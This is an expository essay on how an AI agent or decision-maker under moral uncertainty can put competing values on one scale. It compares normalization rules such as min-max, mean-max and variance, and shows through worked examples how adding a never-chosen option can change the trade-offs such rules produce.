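# Should an AI's weighing of competing values depend on which options are available?

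## What it means to put competing values on one scale

An artificial agent that pursues more than one goal must decide how much of one to give up for another. A delivery robot trades speed against safety, and an assistant that manages someone's files trades the user's time against the user's privacy. An agent or its designer faces a related problem when they have some confidence in each of several conflicting moral views, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. In the usual formal treatment of both problems, a separate value function for each value or moral view scores every outcome by how well it serves that value or view, and the agent adds the scores and chooses the option with the highest total.

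Adding up competing values requires a common scale, and there is no agreement on where that scale should come from. A designer can fix it in advance, or the agent can derive it from the best and worst outcomes it could bring about, or from the outcomes that are likely to occur. If the agent derives the scale, its trade-offs depend on its option set (or menu), meaning the options open to it in a given decision. Adding a new option may then change which of two existing options the agent chooses, even if it would never choose the new one. Some philosophers consider this a defect, while others think it is worth accepting in order to have a scale at all.

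### Why value functions have no common unit

Putting competing values on one scale is difficult because of how value functions get their numbers. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with a moral theory that only ranks options, including gambles between them. If the ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a standard set of consistency conditions on preferences under risk, then a value function can represent it. We can use that function to compare gaps between options, for example to say that the step from A to B is twice the step from B to C. But the function is not unique, because multiplying all its numbers by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, gives another function that represents exactly the same ranking. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and different sizes of degree but describe the same temperatures.

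The choice of zero does not affect the ranking, because adding a constant to one value function changes every option's total by the same amount. The choice of unit can affect it. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two equally credible theories and three options. The first theory scores A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the second scores them at 0, 90 and 100. Added at face value, the totals are 10, 99 and 100, so C wins. Dividing the second theory's scores by ten does not change what that theory implies, but the totals become 10, 18 and 10, so B wins. Neither theory gives a reason to prefer one calculation over the other, so "the option with the highest total" does not pick out any option until someone chooses a scale.

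The same problem turns up in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical reward. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that if one theory's rewards are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets undue influence simply because its numbers are bigger.

MacAskill and colleagues show that a judgement shared by two moral views may not give them a common scale, because the scale can change with the people being compared. Utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that maximizes total wellbeing, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for the badly off, agree that saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and that the utilitarian values a life at its length and the prioritarian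 at the square root of its length. If both are sixteen, saving the second person is worth 25 − 16 = 9 on the utilitarian view and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If both are sixty-four, saving the second person is still worth 9 on the utilitarian view but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian one, so one prioritarian unit equals about seventeen utilitarian units (the book rounds to 0.5 and gets eighteen).

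This rules out one anchor, but another might work better. MacAskill and colleagues separate the question of whether two moral views ever have a true common unit from the practical question of what an agent should do when it cannot find one.

### Three ways to choose the unit

Normalization means rescaling value functions so that it makes sense to add them. Write v₁, v₂ and so on for the value functions, s₁, s₂ for the amounts by which the agent divides them, and w₁, w₂ for their weights, the multipliers that the values get after normalization. Under moral uncertainty the weight is usually the agent's credence in the view. The total score of an option x is then

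U(x) = w₁ · v₁(x)/s₁ + w₂ · v₂(x)/s₂ + …

Normalization rules differ in how they set s. Three of them matter most in what follows, each applied to some set of options, with p(x) as the probability of option x and "mean v" as the average of v under those probabilities:

- Min-max normalization: s = max v − min v
- Mean-max normalization: s = max v − mean v
- Variance normalization: s = √( Σ p(x) · (v(x) − mean v)² ), the standard deviation of v

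Min-max normalization rescales every value function so that its best and worst outcomes are one unit apart. Economists call it the zero-one rule, and the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral uncertainty, arguing that it treats theories as fairly as an election treats voters. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay on combining value functions, bases its case for mean-max normalization on what an agent is for. In the essay, the options are policies, complete plans for what the agent does in every situation it may meet. The mean is what a randomly chosen policy would achieve, the maximum is what the best policy would achieve, and the job of an agent with a single value function is to get from the mean to the maximum. Variance normalization, which *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively ranks above its rivals, compares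 values by how many standard deviations an option is above or below average, much like a z-score.

The mean-max and variance rules need the probabilities p(x), and counting each option once is a poor substitute. MacAskill and colleagues give two theories that score four options at 18, 16, 6, 0 and at 10, 4, 4, 22. Both have a variance of 54. The agent then notices two ways of carrying out the last option, with no moral difference between them. With five options, the first theory has a variance of 59.2 and the second 66.2, so the second loses influence for no good reason. Giving each option a size, technically a probability measure, and splitting that size when the option splits avoids this problem. Min-max normalization doesn't have the problem, because listing an option twice doesn't change a theory's highest or lowest score.

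All three formulas also leave open which set of options to use. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes "narrow" versions, which normalize within the decision at hand, from "broad" ones, which normalize across all the decisions the agent might face. So the formula alone doesn't settle whether an agent's trade-offs depend on the available options. Under min-max normalization, for example, they do if the agent normalizes over only the options it has today, but not if it normalizes over every conceivable outcome.

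### Weights and exchange rates

People who say that an agent "weighs privacy and time equally" may mean either of two things. They may be talking about weights, the w's in the formula. Or they may be talking about the exchange rate, which is how much of one value, in its raw units, the agent gives up for one unit of the other. For two values the exchange rate is

(w₂/s₂) ÷ (w₁/s₁)

units of the first value per unit of the second. With equal weights it reduces to s₁/s₂. Now let the range of privacy outcomes double while the range for time stays put. Under min-max normalization s₂ doubles, and a privacy point is worth half as many hours as before. The weights are still equal and the exchange rate has changed. Conversely, to hold the exchange rate steady while a range doubles, the agent must double the weight.

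*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) uses a car-buying example to show how far a weight's effect can differ from what the buyer meant by it. A buyer puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars available cost $16,100, $16,000 and $15,900. If the best car on the list scores 10 and the worst scores 0 for each attribute, the $200 difference in price covers the full ten points. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, then scores 7.0, against 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord, although it beats neither of them on anything except price. The buyer chose 0.7 because money matters a great deal to them, but over a $200 range that weight means refusing to pay more than about $7 for an extra mile per gallon.

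The buyer can correct this in two ways. One is to shrink the weight on price in proportion to its range, so that the two changes cancel. With Monat's corrected figures, the weight on price falls to about 0.18 and the Accord wins easily. The other is to set the ends of the scale from experience, say $4,000 and $6,000 for a large television, and keep them fixed whichever models are in the shop. Monat prefers the second method, mainly because people adjust their weights too little.

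### The user's files

Suppose an assistant must deal with a user's files. It has two value functions, one for hours of the user's time saved and one for privacy, and it weights them equally. It can send the files to a contractor (A), process and encrypt them in-house (B), or leave them alone (C). A fourth option, publishing them (D), may or may not be available. D is a dominated option, meaning that some other option is at least as good on every value and better on at least one, so nobody would choose it.

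| Option | Hours saved | Privacy points | Min-max total, menu A, B, C | Min-max total, D added | Total in hours at a fixed 1.5 per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: contractor | 10 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.91 | 16 |
| B: in-house | 6 | 8 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 18 |
| C: leave them | 0 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 9 |
| D: publish | 0 | −36 | not on the menu | 0.00 | −54 |

On the three-option menu, hours run from 0 to 10 and privacy from 4 to 8. If the worst score on each value becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, A gets 1 for time and 0 for privacy, B gets 0.6 and 1, and C gets 0 and 0.5. B wins with a total of 1.6. Adding D leaves the range for hours at 10 but widens the range for privacy from 4 points to 44. A's privacy score of 4, previously the worst, is now 40 points above the worst, so A's total rises to 1 + 40/44 = 1.91. B still has the best privacy score and stays at 1.6, so A wins and the assistant sends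 the files to the contractor.

Adding D flips the choice by changing the exchange rate between hours and privacy points. A saves four more hours than B but scores four points lower on privacy, so A wins exactly when a privacy point is worth less than one hour. On the original menu, a point is worth 10/4 = 2.5 hours, so B wins. With D added, a point is worth 10/44, or about 0.23 hours, so A wins. D doesn't have to be this bad to flip the choice, since any option that saves no time and scores below −2 on privacy pushes the rate under one hour.

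At a fixed rate of 1.5 hours per privacy point, B beats A by 18 to 16 on both menus. This is fixed scaling, normalization that does not depend on the options available. D scores very badly but doesn't affect the other options' scores. It is hard to justify choosing 1.5, since a designer who had chosen 0.9 would have got A on both menus, just as consistently.

The min-max totals illustrate reachable-set scaling, which normalizes by the outcomes the agent could bring about. Under this method, the possibility of publishing the files helps determine how much a privacy point counts, even though the assistant would never publish them.

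Likely-outcome scaling weights outcomes by their probability when normalizing, so a remote possibility counts for little. Suppose that A, B and C equally share the probability not assigned to D. Under variance normalization, if D has a probability of 0.1%, the standard deviation is 4.11 for hours and 2.10 for privacy. A privacy point is then worth 1.95 hours, and B still wins. If D's probability is 1%, the standard deviation for hours is almost unchanged at 4.12, but the one for privacy rises to 4.48. A privacy point is then worth only 0.92 hours, and A wins by 3.32 to 3.24. The winner changes from B to A when D's probability is about 0.8%.

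That threshold seems low for an option nobody would choose. It is low largely because the variance rule squares distances, which gives an extreme outcome a large effect even when it is rare. Mean-max normalization with the same probabilities keeps B ahead until D's probability passes about 7%. The result also depends heavily on what the probabilities describe. If they describe what this assistant will do, and it never publishes anything, then D has a probability of zero and drops out of the calculation. If they describe what a randomly chosen policy would do, D might have a probability of a quarter, and A wins under either rule.

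Economists use the term "menu dependence" for cases where the ranking of two options changes with which other options are available. Amartya Sen defended some of these cases as perfectly reasonable. Trained agents can show menu dependence too. Ecoffet and Lehman built small grid worlds around the trolley problem, in which an agent can let a runaway trolley hit several people or divert it so that it hits one. Their agent combined a utilitarian and a rule-based value function by variance normalization, which rescales the functions to have equal variance. They then added an action, "doomsday", which harms a great many people and which neither function ever ranks first. The agent never took that action, but in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley, it now did nothing, because doomsday had raised the variance of the utilitarian function by more than that of the rule-based one.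 Their formula weights situations by how often the agent meets them but counts every action within a situation equally, so doomsday had its full effect on the scale even though the agent had no chance of choosing it.

### Where AI systems meet the problem

Philosophers have studied how to put competing values on one scale most directly in work on moral uncertainty, and some AI researchers have adopted their framework. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) use credences in ethical theories to represent the share of people who support each theory, and combine the theories' scores into one evaluation that guides an agent's actions. Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital that can save either a patient or a stock of insulin. Since the robot has little time to predict consequences, they divide by ten the credence that weights its utilitarian score for saving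 the insulin. They reasonably leave to other work the question of how the theories get their scores, but a tenfold cut in credence means little if the theory's scores could just as well have been ten times larger.

Developers face the same arithmetic when they train a model on several rewards at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

The oldest form of the problem is combining the preferences of several people. The usual argument for adding them up, set out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It implies that, under certain conditions, an AI serving many people must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) explain in *Policy Aggregation* why observing people doesn't reveal them. Doubling one person's reward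 function can change which policy is best for the group but not which is best for that person, so someone watching that person act cannot tell the original function from the doubled one.

They respond by avoiding sums of raw rewards and using voting methods, which count only each person's ranking of policies. Since the number of policies is enormous, they measure a policy's rank for a given person by the share of all achievable policies that the person likes less. This removes the arbitrary units, but the shares still depend on which policies are achievable.

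Other researchers keep the sum and choose a convention for scaling the values. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents each stakeholder's preferences as a list of weights on features of a transplant policy. The method rescales each list so that the squares of its weights sum to one, then averages the lists. According to the paper, one could instead make the weights themselves sum to one. This choice can change the exchange rate between features. If one stakeholder cares only about the first of two features and another cares about both equally, a unit of the second feature is worth 0.41 units of the first when the squares sum to one, and 0.33 when the weights do. Both conventions count as fixed scaling because neither depends on which policies are available.

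## The case for a scale that ignores the available options

Suppose someone has promised to help a friend move house, and keeping the promise would mean missing four hours of paid work. They decide that the promise matters more. They then learn that they could also sell the friend's secrets to a newspaper, which they would never do and which would be a far worse betrayal than not turning up. People who favour fixed scaling think this discovery should make no difference to the original choice. Breaking the promise would hurt the friend just as much, and the work would pay the same, so if the promise outweighed the work before, it still does.

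An agent can follow this principle in two ways. It can normalize over every conceivable option, which MacAskill and colleagues, following Amartya Sen, call a "Broad" account. Or it can skip normalization and use exchange rates between values set by someone's judgement. An assistant that works for one person could take its rates from that person, who presumably has some idea of how many hours they would give up to keep a document private.

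### What goes wrong when each decision has its own scale

Much of the case for fixed scaling comes from the faults of the alternative. Lockhart's rule applies min-max normalization separately within each decision. *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (Sepielli, 2013) raises several objections to this rule, and MacAskill and colleagues take up the two that concern the scale itself.

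One objection to Lockhart's rule is that it cannot represent a decision as having higher stakes on one moral view than on another. Suppose an agent divides its credence between utilitarianism and a view on which lying is always wrong. In one decision, a lie would spare someone a pinprick, and in another it would save a million lives. The second decision matters far more to a utilitarian, but the rule sets the gap between lying and not lying at one unit for both views in both decisions. The agent therefore lies in both cases if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50% and in neither if it is below, regardless of how many lives the lie would save.

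Switching to another formula doesn't help here. When there are only two options, the standard deviation and the distance from mean to maximum are both fixed fractions of the gap between the options' values, so dividing by either one cancels the size of the gap. If the two options are equally probable, an agent using any of the three normalization rules will follow whichever of the two views it finds more credible. MacAskill and colleagues criticize that policy elsewhere in their book.

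Sepielli also objects that the rule gives contradictory comparisons in different decisions. For example, the assistant with the user's files lowered its rate for a privacy point from 2.5 hours to 0.23 when publishing became possible. If these rates are meant to describe how much privacy and time matter, the assistant first holds that the privacy at stake between A and B matters more than the time and then that it matters less, even though it has learned nothing new about either.

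Lockhart defended the rule as a way of being fair to competing theories. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, replies that moral theories can't be treated fairly or unfairly. He calls Lockhart's solution "exogenous", meaning that it imposes a comparison from outside instead of finding out how the theories' values actually compare. What the agent ought to do would then depend partly on which method someone had picked for imposing comparisons, which seems irrelevant. This complaint also applies to Broad accounts, because they impose a scale from outside. Sepielli's arguments therefore support fixed exchange rates, but not every way of fixing them.

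### The reply, and when an AI can use it

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour normalizing variance within each decision, so these objections threaten their own view. They reply that their rule is only for moral theories that have no common unit. If there is no fact about how two theories compare, there is no fact about which has more at stake in a decision, so the rule cannot get this wrong. Using it across different decisions also involves no contradiction, because it is a procedure for reaching a decision, like a voting rule, and not a claim about how the theories compare.

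They also explain why an agent in this position shouldn't just pick a unit and stick to it, since that choice can settle in advance which theory prevails. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average wellbeing and total utilitarianism by the sum. Suppose the two are incomparable and someone sets the unit by treating them as equal in a world with one inhabitant. In the actual world, with its billions of people, almost every decision about population will then follow total utilitarianism, because a small change in the average corresponds to a huge change in the total. If the person sets the unit at a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, almost every decision will follow average utilitarianism.

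In cases like this the reply removes the contradiction, but the normalized scores no longer measure how much privacy matters, so the assistant cannot offer them as a reason for sending the files to a contractor. The assistant also still switches from B to A when D appears. Whether the switch is irrational depends on contraction consistency, the principle that removing unchosen options should not change the choice.

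An AI whose values have a known exchange rate cannot give this reply. MacAskill and colleagues themselves give the best example, in a later chapter. Abel is unsure whether only pleasure has value, only accomplishment does, or both do. But he is sure how the two would trade off if both had value, and he uses that rate to compare the theories. Suppose he has 60% credence that only pleasure has value, 40% that only accomplishment does, and negligible credence that both do.

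| Option | Value if only pleasure counts | Value if only accomplishment counts | Expected value at Abel's own rate | Min-max total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mostly pleasure | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0.6 |
| B: mostly accomplishment | 0 | 200 | 80 | 0.4 |
| C: some of each | 50 | 100 | 70 | 0.5 |

Abel should choose B according to his own exchange rate between accomplishment and pleasure. Min-max normalization ranks B last because it treats the best available accomplishment as worth no more than the best available pleasure, while Abel thinks it is worth twice as much. His beliefs don't seem irrational, so the fault must lie with the normalization. An assistant is in the same position if its designer has told it that a privacy point is worth 1.5 hours, and it would discard that information by rescaling.

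Broad normalization throws away the same information. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian who counts only humans with one who also counts each animal at half the value of a human. A world of 100 humans scores 100 on both views. Adding 800 animals leaves the first score at 100 and raises the second to 500. If these worlds and an empty one were the only conceivable options, Broad min-max normalization would divide the first view's scores by 100 and the second's by 500. A human life would then count for a fifth as much on the view that includes animals as on the other. Sepielli describes a similar case in which a student learns about factory farming and comes to suspect that it is as bad as cruelty to humans. The student concludes that factory farming may be terrible, and it would be odd to conclude instead that cruelty to humans may be fairly mild.

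The objection about stakes also applies to Broad accounts, in a different form. They allow one decision to matter more than another on a given view, but they don't allow one view to have less at stake overall than another. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Meursault, who reads more and more nihilist literature. He stops believing that art has value, then other people's interests, and finally his own happiness. It seems natural to say that he sees less and less value in the world. On a Broad account, each loss increases the weight of whatever he still values, until he loses the last value and everything suddenly drops to zero.

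MacAskill and colleagues suggest a compromise for an agent that knows some exchange rates but not others. Comparable theories keep their common scale, and the agent normalizes them as a group against the theories that aren't comparable. An assistant that knows how its user trades hours against money, but not how either compares with privacy, would treat hours and money as one group. If it normalized separately within each decision, a new option could change how much privacy counts, but not how many dollars an hour is worth.

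### Fixing exchange rates by judgement

The source of known exchange rates is less clear. Sepielli once proposed that two theories could share a scale if they agreed on a background ranking of some actions, including the relative sizes of the gaps between them. He now accepts that this fails, because two theories can agree that one gap is three times another and still differ about how large both gaps are. The attempt to compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism by the value of saving a second life fails for much the same reason.

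He later proposed that the comparison is part of what the person believes. The student is torn between versions of the two theories that agree on how bad cruelty to humans is, rather than between the theories in the abstract. This seems right about the student, and it explains why some comparisons feel obvious. But it can't provide a rate when nobody has one in mind, and an AI will often have to trade off things its user has never thought of comparing.

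A rate doesn't have to be exact to be useful. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) makes this point about comparing people. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his are in a concentration camp, hardly anyone would dispute that Zara is better off. When their circumstances are roughly equal, there may be no way to tell who is better off. Pivato shows that even such crude comparisons can narrow down the acceptable social choices considerably. He thinks they are enough to settle many public questions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

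The same approach would help the assistant. In-house processing beats the contractor whenever a privacy point is worth more than one hour. If a user can say only that a point is worth between 1.2 and 3 hours, that is enough to choose in-house processing, and the designer doesn't have to defend 1.5 in particular. If the user's range is 0.5 to 2 hours, it doesn't settle the choice.

The assistant's next step depends on why the range is wide. Pivato distinguishes cases where a precise comparison exists but nobody knows it from cases where none exists. The assistant could ask the user more questions in the first case, but that won't help in the second, where it may have to rely on a rule for incomparable values.

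### Relative utilitarianism and the choice of a reference set

In economics, relative utilitarianism uses min-max normalization to combine the preferences of several people. Each person's scale runs from 0 to 1, and everyone gets the same weight. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One of these conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two alternatives to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens mainly remove the part of this condition that stops the strength of people's preferences from affecting the result.

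Suppose Ann prefers tea to coffee and Bob prefers coffee to tea. To work out whose preference is stronger from their preferences alone, we need to know how each of them compares the two drinks with other things, as well as with each other. For example, we could ask what risk of getting nothing each would accept for a chance at their favourite. Any scale built this way depends on some other alternatives, and fixed scaling can at most keep those alternatives the same.

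Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. They imagine a social planner and ask how the planner trades one person's chances against another's. If Ann's probability of getting her best alternative instead of her worst goes up by one percentage point, how far can Bob's fall before the planner objects? They show that the answer must be one percentage point, whatever the two people's preferences are, if the planner's choices satisfy four conditions:

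- Pareto: the planner respects unanimous preferences.
- Separability: the rate between Ann and Bob depends only on their own preferences. This rules out giving Ann extra weight because her tastes differ from everyone else's.
- Invariance: the rate doesn't change when people change their minds only about redundant alternatives, meaning ones that everybody considers equivalent to some lottery over the rest. Given enough variety in people's preferences, this rules out giving Bob less weight because he has bad taste.
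- Anonymity: the planner treats everyone symmetrically.

Harsanyi's theorem left the weights open, and these conditions make them equal on the zero-to-one scale. The result requires at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people, and it covers a restricted class of preferences. An earlier derivation in Dhillon's *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (1995) used similar axioms, but Börgers and Choo found errors in the published version and don't know whether anyone can repair them. They aim to describe what a planner who satisfies their own conditions must be doing, and take no position on whether a planner ought to satisfy them.

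None of the conditions determines which alternatives belong in the set. The proof takes the set as given, so someone has to choose it. Invariance keeps the scale unchanged when a redundant option is added, but publishing the user's files is not redundant. It is far worse for privacy than A, B or C, so no lottery over those three could be equivalent to it.

Suppose the assistant's designer chooses a reference set once and applies it to every later menu. If the set is A, B and C, a privacy point is always worth 2.5 hours, and the assistant picks B even when it could publish the files. If the set also includes D, a point is always worth 0.23 hours, and the assistant picks A even when publishing is impossible. Both designs are consistent, and in both the designer has set the exchange rate by judgement, by listing outcomes instead of choosing a number. Listing outcomes may be easier for people,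 as with Monat's advice to fix the ends of a price scale from experience. It can also hide the judgement, since a designer who adds a catastrophe to the list for completeness may not realize that this gives everyday privacy little weight.

### The trouble with every conceivable option

A designer who doesn't want to choose a reference set might include every conceivable option. This is the Broad account, and its first problem is that nobody can apply it. MacAskill and colleagues point out that even a method that uses only rankings would require the agent to know roughly what share of all conceivable options is better than the one it is considering. For min-max normalization, the assistant would need to know the worst conceivable loss of privacy, which could be the publication of this user's files, or of everyone's medical records, or permanent surveillance of the whole population. It would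 also need to know the largest conceivable saving of time. Rough guesses aren't good enough, because an error in a range changes the exchange rate by the same factor. If the assistant sets the range for privacy a thousand times too wide, it will value each privacy point at a thousandth of the right amount.

Some views, such as total utilitarianism, have no best or worst outcome, because adding a happy person always makes the world better and adding a miserable one always makes it worse. Min-max and mean-max normalization are undefined for these views. MacAskill and colleagues consider it an advantage of variance normalization that it can handle many of them, provided that the probability of outcomes falls quickly enough as they get more extreme.

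But the answer then depends on how quickly the probability falls. Suppose a view scores a world by its number of happy people. If each additional person makes a world half as probable, the standard deviation is about 1.41 people. If each additional person makes a world a tenth as probable, it is about 0.35, so a happy person counts for four times as much after normalization. Both distributions give a finite scale, and it is hard to see what would make either one correct for everything conceivable.

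A view can also count for very little in ordinary decisions because its best and worst outcomes are so remote. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose value runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony up to saving 10 billion lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is simply wrong. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. Under Broad min-max normalization she must tell the truth, because one lie on the absolutist view counts for as much as the whole range of utilitarian value. If her family has four members, and a life of agony is as bad as saving a life is good, she must tell the truth as long as her credence in the absolutist view is above about one in five billion.

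MacAskill and colleagues use this case to argue for variance normalization, which reduces the problem. The absolutist view puts nearly all options at one end of its scale or the other, so its standard deviation is large compared with its range, and dividing by it shrinks the gap between lying and not lying. How much this helps depends on how probable the utilitarian extremes are. Suppose half of all options are wrong on the absolutist view, and one option in a million lies at a utilitarian extreme, split evenly between the best and the worst. The utilitarian standard deviation is then about 10 million lives. After normalization, Sophie's family counts for 0.0000004 units and the lie counts for 2 units against, so the absolutist view still prevails at any credence in it above about one in five million.

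## The case for scaling by what the agent can reach

Sophie's utilitarian scale runs from 10 billion lives of agony to 10 billion lives saved, but nothing she says to the murderer at the door could bring about either. If she normalizes over her two actual options, the utilitarian range shrinks to the four lives of her family and the absolutist range is still one lie. The difference between her options then counts as one unit on each view, so her 99% credence in utilitarianism leads her to lie.

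People who favour reachable-set scaling think it fits the purpose of normalization, which is to keep any view from having more influence over an agent's choice than the agent's confidence in that view justifies. A value function can influence the choice only through the differences between options the agent has. If the scale also includes outcomes the agent cannot bring about, a view loses influence whenever much of its range lies among those outcomes, as utilitarianism did in Sophie's case.

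### An equal say in the decision

Lockhart built this idea into his min-max rule, the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which applies to "all possible actions in a situation". If a theory ranks all the actions equally, they all count as maximally right. MacAskill and colleagues compare the principle to range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate from, say, 0 to 10 and the candidate with the highest total wins.

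They accept Lockhart's aim, which they call "equal say", that a theory's influence across a wide variety of decisions should depend only on the agent's credence in it. But they think variance normalization achieves this better than min-max. In one argument, they treat a value function as a point in space, with one coordinate for its score on each option. A function that scores all options the same has no influence on the choice, so a function's distance from the nearest such function is a natural measure of its influence. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the function's scores, so giving theories equal say means giving them equal variance.

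This depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we instead measure distance by the largest change to any single score, the distance to the nearest flat function is half the range, and the same argument leads to min-max normalization.

Their other argument is based on voting power. Suppose we don't yet know how an agent will divide its credence among theories, and we slightly increase its credence in one of them. The agent's decisions should then improve by that theory's own standards. The theories have equal say only if the expected improvement is the same whichever one we picked. MacAskill and colleagues report that only variance normalization meets this condition. This seems the better of the two arguments because it doesn't rely on a choice of geometry. Neither argument determines which options to include.

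### Keeping incomparability contained

They tentatively prefer "Narrow" scaling, which uses only the options in the decision at hand, partly because an agent can at least roughly survey those options.

The other reason concerns views on which many options cannot be compared. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which one person's wellbeing can never be compared with another's. On the second view, an option is better only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. This person can save a hundred lives, prevent a headache for somebody else, or do nothing. On utilitarianism, these options are worth 1,000,000, 1 and 0. On the other view, both kinds of help are better than doing nothing but cannot be compared with each other.

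A natural way to handle such gaps would leave the person unable to conclude that saving a hundred lives is better. It fills in the missing comparisons with numbers, in every way the view allows, and calls one option better only if it wins every time. One permitted way of filling the gaps gives the hundred lives a score of 1 and the headache a score of a trillion. Even at 0.01% credence, the headache then gets an expected score of about 100 million, against about a million for the lives. Almost every real decision helps some people at the expense of others, so the person would face the same problem nearly everywhere.

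Narrow variance normalization prevents this. With the numbers least favourable to saving the lives, the headache option gets 1 and the other two get about 0. Rescaled utilitarianism gives saving the lives 1 and the other two options about 0. The two functions have the same variance, so the choice depends only on credence, and saving the lives wins by 99.99 to 0.01.

Broad scaling gives less protection. Suppose one standard deviation on the utilitarian scale is 10 million lives, as in the version of Sophie's case with rare extremes. A hundred lives come to 0.00001 units. The filled-in rival could still put the headache a full unit above the lives, and 0.01% of that unit is 0.0001, ten times the utilitarian value of the hundred lives.

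But Narrow scaling can fail in the same way if the available options include a catastrophe. Suppose we add a fourth option that would kill a billion people, and give all four options equal size. The utilitarian standard deviation becomes enormous, and the gap between the lives and the headache shrinks to about 0.0000002 units. The rival view agrees that killing a billion people is worse than doing nothing, but one permitted way of assigning numbers to that view makes it only slightly worse, so the view's scale barely changes. Its preference for the headache, weighted by 0.01%, is then about a thousand times stronger than the utilitarian preference for the lives. So the argument for Narrow scaling works only if the agent's real options include nothing so extreme, and a powerful agent might have such options.

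### A fixed number of points for each view

In *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, Leicht (2023) interprets equal say differently. Each view gets the same number of points to distribute over the available options, as in cumulative voting, where a voter can spread a fixed number of votes over the candidates or give them all to one. The agent divides a view's scores, which must not be negative, by their sum and multiplies by the fixed total.

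Under this rule, unlike min-max normalization, a view can have little at stake in a decision. In Leicht's example, the agent can create a trillion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or a hundred people with a wellbeing of 101 each. If each view has 100 points to distribute, practically all of total utilitarianism's points go to the larger world, while average utilitarianism's split 50.25 to 49.75 in favour of the smaller one. The agent therefore chooses the larger world if its credence in total utilitarianism is above about 0.5%, whereas under min-max it would follow whichever view had more credence. Leicht thinks the result correctly reflects the stakes. Others may see it as the kind of bias towards the total view that led MacAskill and colleagues to normalize.

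A more basic problem is that the rule's result depends on where each scale's zero is set. For the user's files, A, B and C save 10, 6 and 0 hours and score 4, 8 and 6 on privacy. If 100 points per value are divided in proportion to these scores, A totals 84.7 and B 81.9, so the assistant sends the files to the contractor. Subtracting 4 from every privacy score leaves the differences between the options unchanged, but A now totals 62.5 and B 104.2, so the assistant keeps the files in-house. Leicht replies that most theories with numerical scores come with some natural zero or ratio. That is plausible for total wellbeing, but it is hard to say what zero privacy would be.

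### Scaling over policies

Lockhart's rule treats each decision separately. The version in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* instead normalizes over the policies an agent can follow, on the ground that policies are what it "really has control over". For each value function v, the agent works out the expected value of following each policy π, and divides v by

s = max E[v | π] − min E[v | π]

where the maximum and minimum are taken over all policies. If v has the same expected value under every policy, the agent leaves it out, since nothing it does could make a difference to that value.

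Using expected values keeps the range from being widened by disasters that the agent could attempt but would probably fail to cause. Suppose the assistant could try to publish the user's files, but an outside filter would stop 99% of attempts and leave the files where they are. The expected privacy score of trying is 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 36 = 5.58. That is better than the contractor's 4, so the range stays the same and a privacy point is still worth 2.5 hours. The attempt changes the choice to the contractor only if its chance of success is above about 19%. That chance assumes the assistant tries, so it may be high even if the assistant never would.

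The formulas also differ when the options are policies. Suppose that half the time the assistant faces a task where it can save or waste an hour, and half the time one where it can protect or lose a privacy point. Hours and privacy points then have equal scales under all three rules. Now suppose the time-saving task is equally likely to arrive in black or blue ink, and the assistant notices which. Nobody cares about the ink, but the number of policies grows from four to eight, because a policy can now prescribe different actions for the two colours. If all policies are equally probable, the standard deviation for hours falls from 0.25 to about 0.18, and an hour counts for 41% more under variance normalization. Min-max and mean-max are unaffected. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* treats this as a serious worry about the variance rule, since an agent could never safely ignore irrelevant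 details.

A commenter on the essay objects that min-max lets behaviour depend on very remote counterfactuals, and suggests giving a dollar the same value on every theory instead. This ties the scale to resources the agent actually uses, but a theory on which money matters very little would then get a huge weight. Another commenter proposes replacing the dollar with a small slice of everything the agent owns. This would help with a theory on which money in particular matters little, but not with one on which none of the agent's resources matter much.

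### The price of control

A follow-up essay, *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, gives these formulas a common interpretation, in which each value has an advocate who cares about nothing else. Each formula normalizes a value by dividing it by how much of it the advocate would sacrifice elsewhere to take control of the agent's decisions. The formulas differ in who would otherwise be in control.

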